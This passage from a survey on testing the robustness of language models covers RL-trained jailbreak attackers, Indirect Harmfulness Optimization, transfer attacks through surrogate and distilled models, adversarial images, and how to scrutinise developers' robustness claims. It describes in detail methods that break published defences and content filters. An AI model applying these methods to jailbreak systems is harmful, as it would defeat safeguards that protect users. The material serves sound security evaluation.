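In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested an attacker model that tried to make a GPT-5-series model break a higher-priority instruction, such as one from a developer. They compared independent attempts with a sequence in which the attacker could see its earlier results, using the same number of queries for each. The sequence succeeded more often, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

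Matching query budgets can easily remove an attack's ability to use feedback. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* gave most attacks 512 attempts per request. To match this, the researchers ran PAIR as 512 conversations of one round each, so no conversation received any feedback. PAIR's success rate on an undefended Llama-3-8B rose from 19% to 33%, but the 33% is a result for repeated sampling. A sequential attack with 512 queries might have done better.

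The attacker model may also refuse to attack. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with five conversations per target, the attacker model declined to write a prompt on three of the ten possible attack turns against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting those turns as resistance would overstate the target's robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* avoided this problem in its reinforcement-learning attack by using an attacker model without safety training.

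### Training the attacker

Unlike a rewriting model, which starts afresh with each request, a trained attacker carries what it has learned from one request to the next. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe the usual reinforcement-learning loop in *Active Attacks*. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. That probability is the reward, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts with high rewards.

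*The Attacker Moves Second* uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model that rewrites prompts. In each session the attacker has five rounds to improve a prompt, and the best result counts. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each example, or 160 queries, before using the results to update the attacker's weights. For several defences the reward also used the target's token probabilities, so these attacks had more access than an ordinary API user.

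Training can fail when successes are too rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training compares K prompts written for the same request. If all K fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from the comparison. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, the chance of a useful group is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With ten prompts per group and a 10% success rate, about 65% of groups contain at least one success and are useful for training. With a 0.1% success rate, only about 1% of groups are useful, and if the success rate is zero, training never starts. A score-based image attack has the same problem when the scores are constant around an image.

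Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with prompt injection in *Climbing the Hill*. They targeted two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, at a medium reasoning setting. Their attacker had only four billion parameters and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. They solved the problem by training the attacker on a series of increasingly robust models. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded, across 560 test cases.

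| Models used in training, in order | Luna | Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| The model under test together with an undefended Llama model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then the model under test | 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then the model under test | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The zeros are a clear false pass. Every row had the same targets, and all but the second used the same training algorithm. Starting with an easier model helps only if the attacker then has some success against the next one. Yin and colleagues recommend checking for this success before each stage, which takes much less compute than a failed training run.

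A positive control might not have caught the problem. In an earlier test on a different benchmark, the same algorithm broke GPT-5-nano on 95% of single attempts. An evaluator who used that test as a control would have trusted the 0% result on Luna. The control model needs to be about as hard to attack as the target, or at least hard enough that the attack doesn't succeed straight away.

Trained attackers also tend to settle on a few kinds of attack. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this over 24 rounds of training. By the twelfth round, a measure of the variety the attacker had retained was 0.891 when the target was also training and 0.496 when the target was fixed. Evaluators normally attack a fixed model, where the narrowing was greater. Tava attributes the narrowing mainly to rewarding only success, because prompts that resemble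 earlier successes are more likely to work.

A model can withstand a trained attacker simply because its developers have fixed the few weaknesses that attacker tends to find. Yun and colleagues show this with a method that periodically trains the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restarts the attacker so that it has to look for new ones. They compared it with an existing method that also tried to encourage variety, and hardened one copy of the target against each attacker's prompts. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy hardened with the old attacker's prompts, while the old attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy hardened with the new attacker's prompts.

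Attackers may also generalise poorly to new goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an attacker's success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on other kinds.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* applied these methods to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had used fixed lists of known prompts or generic attacks with small budgets, and had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of computation. Success rates exceeded 90% for most defences.

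| Defence | How it works | Fixed prompts | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model so that harmful answers break down | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| RPO | Adds protective text to the prompt | – | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% (search) |
| Spotlighting | Marks which parts of the input to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% (search) |
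| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to block injections | 0–1% | 71% (search) |

RPO is the only defence that the researchers attacked both with and without gradients. The two success rates are almost the same, so there is no sign of masking, and the gradient attack was enough to show that the defence fails. For the other 11 defences, the results show that the original evaluations were too weak, but not whether a gradient attack would also have failed.

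Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know this, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the full design.

In these experiments, the trained attacker did badly at first against one defence, Data Sentinel, then improved sharply after it had found a few partial successes. A flat curve early in training therefore doesn't mean the attack has converged. Attackers also learned to raise their scores without achieving the goal, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

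### Indirect Harmfulness Optimization

Choosing a suitable attack for each defence takes expertise and a lot of computation. *All you need to break LLMs* proposes a single method, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), that needs no changes between defences. The researchers hope it can do for language models what AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

The attacker model is LLaDA-8B-Base, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model fills in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can write a short prompt to fit a given request without anyone telling it what strategy to use. The baseline is Inpainting, an existing method that attacks with the untrained model.

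The judge is StrongREJECT, a model that rates the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. The researchers wanted a graded score because a yes-or-no judge gives no guidance on requests where the attack has not yet succeeded. The judge also had to give low scores to nonsense, because models defended with Circuit Breakers often produce incoherent text, which some other judges rated as harmful.

Training runs in cycles. The attacker writes many prompts for each request, the target answers them, and the judge scores the answers. For each request, the prompts that led to the most harmful answers become preferred examples and those at the bottom become rejected ones. The attacker then trains on pairs of a preferred prompt p⁺ and a rejected prompt p⁻, using a standard method known as direct preference optimisation:

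loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(p⁺) / π₀(p⁺) ) − log( π(p⁻) / π₀(p⁻) ) ] )

Here π(p) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt p, and π₀(p) is that probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the attacker to its original behaviour. The loss falls as preferred prompts become more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to their probabilities before training. The improved attacker then writes the prompts for the next cycle, some of which may succeed on requests where the earlier version failed.

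The method doesn't need gradients through the target or the judge, so it works on a target that includes filters or other separate components. It also trains on each pair of prompts repeatedly within a cycle, which saves queries compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, where each training step needs new answers from the target. Training still takes about 1,500 queries per request before the final attack begins, since the settings specify six cycles of 15,360 prompts each, spread across 60 requests.

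### Testing three defences for a gap

The researchers tested several attacks on Llama-3-8B and on versions with added defences. These defences include Circuit Breakers, latent adversarial training (which disturbs the model's internal activations during training) and continuous adversarial training (which disturbs the numerical representation of its input during training). The table shows each attack's success rate on the 60 training requests and, in brackets, that rate as a share of the attack's success rate on the undefended model.

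| Version | GCG | Best-of-N | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% (0%) | 5% (7%) | 62% (85%) |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% (19%) | 0% (0%) | 55% (75%) |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% (4%) | 0% (0%) | 57% (78%) |

GCG loses most or all of its success on every defence, while IHO keeps at least three quarters of its success. More than half of the requests can still be jailbroken, but an evaluator who ran only GCG would conclude that the defences had almost solved the problem. The 62% for Circuit Breakers is probably too low, because the reinforcement-learning attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* reached 100%, though on a different set of requests.

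Best-of-N would also have misled the evaluator. It matches IHO on the undefended model, so it passes the positive control, but it fails almost completely on all three defences. Its results and GCG's would look like two independent attacks confirming that the defences work. Neither attack adapts to the defence by learning from whole answers, so an evaluator should include at least one gradient-free attack that does.

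The gap doesn't prove that the defences mask their gradients. If a model with Circuit Breakers begins by agreeing and then produces nonsense, GCG may have reached its goal using useful gradients and still be counted as a failure. The ECHO experiment showed how much this kind of scoring alone can distort results. The test with random shortlists described in the previous section would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not include it.

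Some details of the comparison also favour IHO. The 512 attempts per request do not include the queries IHO used in training. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps and sampled 50 answers at each, but counted only the last 512 answers, so they would have missed a jailbreak that appeared early and later disappeared.

The results also depend on how harmful an answer must be to count as a success. The table uses a threshold of 0.8 on the judge's scale. With a threshold of 0.5, GCG succeeds on 48% of requests against latent adversarial training and 87% against the undefended model, so it keeps 55% of its success, compared with 19% at the 0.8 threshold. IHO succeeds on every request against both models. The gap remains, but latent adversarial training looks much less like a defence that stops gradient attacks. Against Circuit Breakers, GCG still keeps only 8% of its success.

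The row for continuous adversarial training is also ambiguous, because the paper describes the defence as an addition to Llama-3 but its list of models names a Llama-2-7B version. If the researchers attacked the Llama-2 model, the undefended Llama-3 model is the wrong comparison and the percentages in brackets mean little. The difference between 2% and 57% on the defended model would still show that GCG misses most of the jailbreaks.

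IHO learned more than a set of prompts for its training requests. Without further training, it succeeded on 72% of 40 new requests against Circuit Breakers, 45% against latent adversarial training and 53% against continuous adversarial training. GCG succeeded on 0%, 10% and 0%. The researchers used the same judge to train the attacker and to measure its success, but IHO also outperformed the untrained attacker against all three defences under a second judge.

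They also added a detector that replaces harmful answers with a fixed refusal. GCG can't be run on the combination of Circuit Breakers and this detector. IHO still succeeded on 35% of the training requests against it, and no other attack succeeded on more than 13%.

### Reasoning models behind an API

The same researchers attacked GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model, through an API with a content filter whose design they did not know. They allowed 128 attempts per request and treated anything the filter blocked as an empty answer. IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests, Inpainting on 27.5%, and Jailbreak-R1, an attacker model other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, on 22.5%.

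An evaluator with only the two baselines would have missed at least 57.5 percentage points of the model's vulnerability. Without access to gradients, nobody can tell whether a gradient attack would also have missed it. The researchers also set the model's reasoning to low, so the result is weak evidence about whether longer reasoning would help.

The researchers first considered models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary tests, even though they had a research grant for this kind of work, and for similar reasons they did not test Anthropic's models. Published attacks may therefore concentrate on models whose providers are less strict about blocking attackers, so a lack of reported jailbreaks for other models is weak evidence that those models are robust.

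*The Attacker Moves Second* reports prompt injection results for its search attack against two other reasoning models. The last column covers only the cases where the attack succeeded within 800 queries.

| Target | Fixed prompt | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
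| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

GPT-5 Mini looks perfectly robust under the fixed prompt, but search breaks it in three quarters of cases. It is still harder to attack than Gemini-2.5 Pro, and Spotlighting seems to make it somewhat more robust. The researchers believe several independent runs per case would break it more often. They did not test this, but they saw most searches stop improving after 100 to 200 queries.

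GPT-5 was also harder to attack than other models in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026), which used an evolutionary search and had five people check the answers. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests with Gemini-2.5, 90% with DeepSeek-R1, 88% with o1-mini and 48% with GPT-5, so even GPT-5 was far from robust.

Some results are much better for the defenders. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models' resistance to PAIR from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Qwen3.5-27B scored 99, Claude-4.5 scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 75, while Gemini 3 scored 20 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 11. The low scores show that PAIR can break some current models, so the high scores are evidence of resistance, but a stronger attack might still succeed. PAIR succeeded on only 19% of requests against the undefended Llama-3-8B, while best-of-N and IHO each succeeded on 73%. A sensible next step would be to run a trained attacker on the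 models that scored above 90.

A model can score well on a robustness test because the attacker was allowed too few queries. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a web browser. Handwritten attacks had failed in all 140 trials, so the researchers added an automated attacker that learns from its results, with at most five queries per case. They warn against treating its results as evidence that reinforcement-learning attacks cannot succeed, because a fully trained attacker would use orders of magnitude more queries.

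The strongest evidence of robustness comes from GPT-Red, an OpenAI attack model. Wallace and colleagues trained it against many models at once, using about as much computation as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for its main models. GPT-Red could query its targets repeatedly and often saw their token probabilities. It found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, but its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in a set of prompt-injection tasks that neither GPT-Red nor GPT-5.6 had trained on.

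However, OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low rate may partly reflect resistance to this particular attacker. Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker, which was not used in that training, succeeded on 69.6% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Luna and 18.3% against GPT-5.6-Terra. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and OpenAI ran its model with roughly a high level of reasoning, while Yin and colleagues used a medium one. Still, an evaluator testing such a model's robustness should use attacks that its developers did not use in training.

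## Transferred jailbreaks as a second check

A trained attacker learns from the target's answers, so it needs thousands of them, including at least a few successes. Yin and colleagues' attacker never succeeded when it trained only on GPT-5.6-Luna. A transfer attack avoids this problem because the evaluator develops jailbreaks on a surrogate model that is easier to jailbreak, then sends the finished prompts to the target. The search can proceed even if the target refuses nearly everything.

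Transfer also takes far fewer queries to the target model. Training an attacker with Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) uses 92,160 answers from the target with the settings in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. An attacker trained on an open model queries the closed model only in the final test, which took 100 to 240 prompts per request in the studies of closed models below. This matters when a provider suspends accounts that send many harmful requests.

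Tramèr and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the best transfer attacks on images succeed less than half the time, although undefended classifiers have misclassified up to 98% of transferred images. Transferred jailbreaks have succeeded on 0% to over 90% of requests, depending on the kind of prompt and the model it came from.

### Triggers found with gradients

Zou and colleagues showed that GCG suffixes built on small open models could work on commercial ones, but this transfer has proved unreliable. *All you need to break LLMs* cites Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) for the finding that gradient-based attacks generally transfer poorly. Its comparison includes AmpleGCG, a model that other researchers trained to write GCG-style suffixes. The table shows attack success rates on 60 requests, with 512 attempts per request and a threshold of 0.8 on the judge's scale.

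| Target | GCG, run on the target | AmpleGCG, transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% |

On 40 further requests, AmpleGCG's success rate again ranged from 0% to 25%. The zeros on the hardened models mean little, because AmpleGCG also failed on the ordinary Llama model. A more lenient threshold of 0.5 raises its success rate to 65% on Qwen-2.5-7B but only to 10% on the ordinary Llama model.

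*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) helps explain why some suffixes transfer and others don't. Of the suffix properties the researchers examined, transfer was most strongly linked to how far the suffix shifts a model's internal activations away from the refusal direction, a pattern in those activations associated with refusing. A suffix that only just overcomes refusal on the surrogate may therefore fail on a model that needs a larger shift. Image attacks that stop as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image have a similar weakness.

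Attacks written in ordinary language can transfer much better. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) generated multi-turn conversations on one model, replayed them on others, and found no notable drop in success.

### Prompts from a diffusion language model

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) introduced Inpainting, the method that IHO starts from. Inpainting fixes a harmful answer and uses a diffusion language model to fill in prompts that might plausibly have led to it, without searching against any target.

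Let α be the share of these prompts that would work on a particular target. The chance that at least one of N prompts works is

P = 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

With α at 1%, at least one of 100 prompts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 2,000 almost always does. With α at 0.1%, the figures are 10% and 86%. Lüdke and colleagues argue that α is often large enough because language models train on overlapping text from the internet, and so largely agree about which prompts go with which answers. They support this with their finding that diffusion models with more training data wrote better attacks against hardened targets. But they compared only three models, one of which also differed in its training method.

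They tested ChatGPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, using 100 prompts per method for each of 100 harmful requests. Inpainting succeeded on 53% of requests and best-of-N on 13%. Two gradient attacks transferred from a Llama model succeeded on 4% and 1%. An evaluator who had transferred only the gradient attacks would have thought the model was nearly immune.

Inpainting was also compared with attacks on open models. GCG had the advantage of the target's gradients, while Inpainting generated its 2,000 prompts per request without using the target. MixAT, in the last row, is another form of adversarial training.

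| Target | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| With Circuit Breakers | 8% | 77% | 100% |
| With latent adversarial training | 20% | 6% | 98% |
| With MixAT | 1% | 2% | 88% |

GCG loses most of its success on the three hardened models while Inpainting loses little, so GCG must be missing most of the jailbreaks. Possible causes include masked gradients and a poor choice of loss. The size of the gap depends on the test. Lüdke and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any answer scored above 0.5. In the IHO comparison, with 512 prompts and a threshold of 0.8, Inpainting succeeded on only 32% of requests against Circuit Breakers and 17% against latent adversarial training.

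Developers can also train against this source of prompts. Lüdke and colleagues point to later work in which adversarial training on prompts from a diffusion model greatly reduced Inpainting's success. That training also made the model more robust to other attacks, but an evaluator would need a different attack to measure how much.

### Choosing the surrogate

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what predicts whether jailbreaks transfer between models, using 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average judge score of the model's ten answers. Jailbreaks that were stronger on one model were more likely to work on another, and strength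 predicted transfer better when the two models represented text similarly.

To measure that similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation. The similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or a third. Very similar models never showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar ones showed strong transfer.

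An outside evaluator can't compute this for a closed model, because the API doesn't expose its internal activations. But the evaluator can make a surrogate more similar to the target by distillation, training it to imitate the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of open models. They trained each surrogate on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with some of the surrogate's own refusals to preserve its refusal behavior. Both known jailbreaks and new white-box attacks on the surrogate then transferred better to the target.

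Distillation takes many queries, but none are harmful, so it is less likely to trigger a provider's safety checks. The study included no reasoning models. A surrogate that learns only from a reasoning model's final answers may not pick up weaknesses in that model's hidden chain of reasoning.

*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) compared surrogates for o1-preview, a reasoning model. In this attack, a language model repeatedly revises its strategy based on how likely the surrogate is to give an agreeing answer to each prompt. The table shows success on 50 harmful requests when the researchers sent o1-preview only the best prompt from the search and when they sent every prompt.

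| Surrogate | Best prompt only | Every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers | 14% | 30% |
| Zephyr with adversarial training | 10% | 24% |
| All three together | – | 56% |

Two attacks that queried o1-preview directly, PAIR and a related method called TAP-T, succeeded on 16% and 20% of requests, so direct attacks had missed many jailbreaks. Sending every prompt mattered because the prompt that looks best on the surrogate is often not the best one for the target. (The drop from 10% to 6% in the first row is a difference of two requests, probably due to chance.)

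The two hardened surrogates did better than the ordinary Llama model against o1-preview, as defended surrogates did against defended image classifiers. Against GPT-4o, which was easier to attack, the order was reversed, with a 94% success rate for Llama-2-7B and 78% for the Circuit Breakers model. A model's robustness to one attack doesn't reliably predict whether it will be a good surrogate. This same attack had broken the adversarially trained Zephyr on every request when run on it directly, yet the prompts made on Zephyr still transferred fairly well.

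### An attacker trained on another model

IHO produces an attacker model that writes prompts for any request, so an evaluator can train it on one model and use it on another. *All you need to break LLMs* tests this on many combinations of open models. Attackers worked best on the model they were trained on and transferred well between similarly robust models. They transferred less well in both directions when the models' robustness differed a lot. Attackers trained on weak models were ineffective against strong ones, and attackers trained on strong models had adapted to defences that the weak ones lacked.

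GLM-5.3-Flash was the commercial reasoning model they attacked through an API. An attacker trained on Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model that does not reason at length, succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GLM, compared with 85.0% for the attacker trained on GLM itself. The researchers suggest that the attacker got more frequent rewards when training on Qwen, because Qwen is less robust and more of the first prompts worked. This is an assumption, but it is consistent with Yin and colleagues' attacker also needing an easier model first.

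All the percentages for GLM are multiples of 2.5, as they would be if measured on the 40 requests that the researchers held out of training. If so, the two attackers differ by three requests, which could easily be chance. The result is still strong evidence that a transferred attacker can match one trained on the target. Even without any training queries to GLM, the transferred attacker would have refuted a claim that GLM was robust.

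Qwen-2.5-32B has no added defence, so the transfer to GLM seems to conflict with the finding about mismatched robustness. GLM may not be much more robust than an ordinary open model. Inpainting succeeded on 27.5% of requests against GLM with 128 attempts each, and on 53% against Qwen with four times as many attempts. GLM's low reasoning setting may also have helped the attacker.

### From a non-reasoning model to its reasoning sibling

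A non-reasoning model from the same family as the target is another possible surrogate. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, used DeepSeek V3 as a surrogate for DeepSeek R1 because attacking R1 directly was slow and expensive. They tried to make the model answer mathematics problems incorrectly, not give harmful help, so their results concern reliability more than jailbreaks.

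The researchers started with 1,618 problems that V3 solved correctly. An attacker model had up to 20 attempts to add distracting text to each problem so that V3 would get it wrong, and it succeeded on 574. R1 answered about 114 of those altered problems wrongly, a transfer rate of 20%.

That rate is probably too high. The researchers checked successful attacks on R1 by hand. Only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. If these shares apply to all 114 transferred attacks, only about 55 were real, or about 10% of the 574.

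Rajeev and colleagues also picked three short, irrelevant additions that could go into any problem, tested them on 225 problems, and reported that they tripled R1's error rate, from 1.50% to 4.50%. But the higher figure appears to count an error if any of the three additions produced one, which gives the model three chances to fail. With nothing added, three independent attempts at a 1.50% error rate would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. Errors tend to cluster on the same hard problems, so the proper baseline is somewhat lower, but the tripling is still weak evidence. Individually, the three additions multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0.

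The additions also made the reasoning longer, with 28.0% of R1's answers and 26.4% of o1's growing to more than 1.5 times their original length. Some of this would happen without the additions, since a model that samples its reasoning writes chains of different lengths each time.

Irrelevant text can confuse reasoning models even when nobody has optimised it. In *DAGGER* (2026), adding distracting details to mathematics problems cut the accuracy of reasoning models by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points, even though these models used about five times as many tokens as standard models. To show that an attack has transferred from V3 to R1, an evaluator should therefore compare it with random irrelevant text of the same length. If both work equally well, R1 is easily distracted and the search on V3 did not make the attack more effective.

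For harmful requests, the results on o1-preview and GLM-5.3-Flash are better evidence that jailbreaks transfer to reasoning models. The surrogates in both cases were non-reasoning models from other developers, so a surrogate doesn't have to be from the same model family as the target.

### Transferred images

Because multimodal models accept images, the evaluator can use a surrogate with usable gradients. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, researchers ran ordinary PGD on several public image-text models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or overlook sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

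These attacks make the model misrecognise an image while it still follows its rules, so they are not jailbreaks. The researchers note that images designed to jailbreak a model transfer unreliably, whereas images designed to be misrecognised transfer consistently because different models share low-level visual features. A misrecognised image therefore refutes a claim that a model's vision is robust, but reveals little about how the model handles harmful requests in text. If an image jailbreak fails to transfer, the model may still be easy to jailbreak by other means.

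### What success and failure mean

A transferred jailbreak that works is a real jailbreak, regardless of which model it was developed on. If a developer claims that attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of requests, but transferred prompts succeed on 20% of a representative set, the claim is false. By the subset argument, a direct query attack that succeeded on only 3% was too weak.

The evaluator first has to check that the answers are harmful. In *All you need to break LLMs*, Inpainting's success rate against Circuit Breakers was 36.7% by the judge's labels, but fell to 11.7% after one of the researchers read all 65 answers that the judge had marked as harmful. A similar correction, based on a sample of answers, lowered IHO's success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash, but it was still high.

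A failed transfer attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, and the positive control has to be about as robust as the target. For example, IHO trained directly on the Llama model with latent adversarial training succeeded on 55% of the 60 training requests, so that model is known to be breakable. Transferred Inpainting prompts succeeded on 17% and AmpleGCG on none. If an evaluator used this model as a control and neither attack succeeded on a closed model, AmpleGCG's failure would be uninformative. Inpainting's failure would be some evidence that the closed model is harder to break than the control, because an attack with a 17% success rate would almost never fail on all 60 requests.

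An undefended control would have been misleading, because best-of-N easily breaks the ordinary Llama model but almost never breaks the versions trained with latent adversarial training or MixAT.

An evaluator can find a suitable control by running a simple attack such as PAIR on the closed model and several open reasoning models, then choosing an open model on which the attack works about as well as on the closed one. The control should not be one of the models used to build the transferred attack, since prompts usually work best on the model they came from. If the closed model has a content filter, the control should have a similar one.

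A safety filter on the target matters because the surrogate usually lacks one. Cygnet, a commercial relative of the Llama model with Circuit Breakers, adds a strict filter. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, prompts built on the Circuit Breakers model succeeded on 2% of requests against Cygnet, and PAIR and TAP-T succeeded on none. The filter blocked almost every attempt, but the researchers had not designed the prompts to get past it. An evaluator could test Cygnet more fairly by adding a similar filter to the surrogate and repeating the search.

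## Judging a claim that a reasoning model is robust

Suppose a developer reports that attacks on its reasoning model succeeded on 2% of harmful requests. A customer or reviewer who has to accept or reject that figure usually can't rerun the attacks, but they can ask what access the attacker had, what feedback it received, what resources it had, whether the same attack works on a model known to be breakable, how many attempts it made on each request, and who judged the answers.

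### Access, feedback and budget

Developers often put filters around a model, so a reader first needs to know which version the attacker faced. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An attack success rate for one therefore doesn't apply to the other.

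What the attacker in the test could read also matters. A text-only test may be enough for a model that people can reach only through an API. If anyone can download the weights, the claim has to hold against attackers who use them.

A fixed list of known prompts gives the attacker no feedback, so a low success rate is weak evidence of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a search attack broke GPT-5 Mini in most cases after every fixed prompt had failed. The search attack on separate detector models received each detector's confidence score, which a customer would not normally see. Its success rate may therefore overstate the danger from outsiders, but a low rate under those conditions would be strong evidence of robustness.

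Attack budgets are hard to compare because attacks use them differently. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that GCG's default settings run the target model 256,000 times per request, whereas PAIR needs at most 60 answers from it. But a model runs once for every token it writes. If each answer is 500 tokens long and the attacker model writes another 500 tokens for each one, PAIR takes up to 60,000 runs. GCG therefore makes thousands of times as many queries as PAIR but uses only about four times as much computation.

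Small differences in settings also affect an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in six ways that a careful researcher might choose. The five versions with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, and the one without succeeded on 47%. A ten-point difference between two models tested by different teams may therefore come entirely from the test settings.

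### The positive control

The evaluation should name a control, meaning a model that the same attack broke with the same settings. The control's success rate also allows a rough correction for the jailbreaks that the attack misses. If the attack succeeds on a share s of the requests that can be jailbroken, and on a share m of all requests to the target, then the share of requests on which the target can be jailbroken is about m/s.

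For example, PAIR succeeded on 19% of requests to the undefended Llama-3-8B and IHO on 73%, so PAIR found at most 26% of the requests on which an attack could succeed. If PAIR missed the same share on another model, a 2% success rate there would suggest a true rate of at least 8%. Even that estimate is optimistic about the model's robustness, because weak attacks tend to miss more on hardened models. On the Llama model with Circuit Breakers, PAIR succeeded on none of the 60 requests in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, while IHO succeeded on 62%.

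A reader should also ask whether the defence makes the model less useful, since a model that refuses everything withstands every jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues want developers to report how often a defended model refuses harmless requests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with the Protect AI detector in front of it, and the search attack still succeeded against the detector in 90% of cases.

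### Repeated attempts

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with transferred prompts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

A developer who tries each request once and a researcher who tries it 512 times can correctly report attack success rates of 0.5% and 92% for the same model. Beyer and colleagues ask authors to distinguish these two kinds of result. Attacks such as GCG usually optimise one prompt and test it once, whereas best-of-N makes many attempts.

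The same formula gives an upper bound on p after a run of failures. If p were 3%, 100 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 100 failures, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%. But an attack with p just under 3% still has nearly a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row put p below 3/n at the same confidence level, so ruling out a chance of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts.

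Testing on few requests also makes the measured attack success rate uncertain. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%. Some of the papers they reviewed used as few as 40 requests. If an attack failed on all 40, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%.

Independence often fails, and the direction of the error depends on why:

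- **Requests differ in difficulty.** An average of 0.5% per attempt could mean that every request has a 0.5% chance. It could also mean that 1% of requests succeed half the time and the rest never do. After 512 attempts, the attacker has broken 92% of requests in the first case and 1% in the second. The formula applied to an average therefore gives a ceiling.
- **The attacker learns.** If each failure helps the attacker choose the next prompt, later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones, and the formula gives too low a figure.
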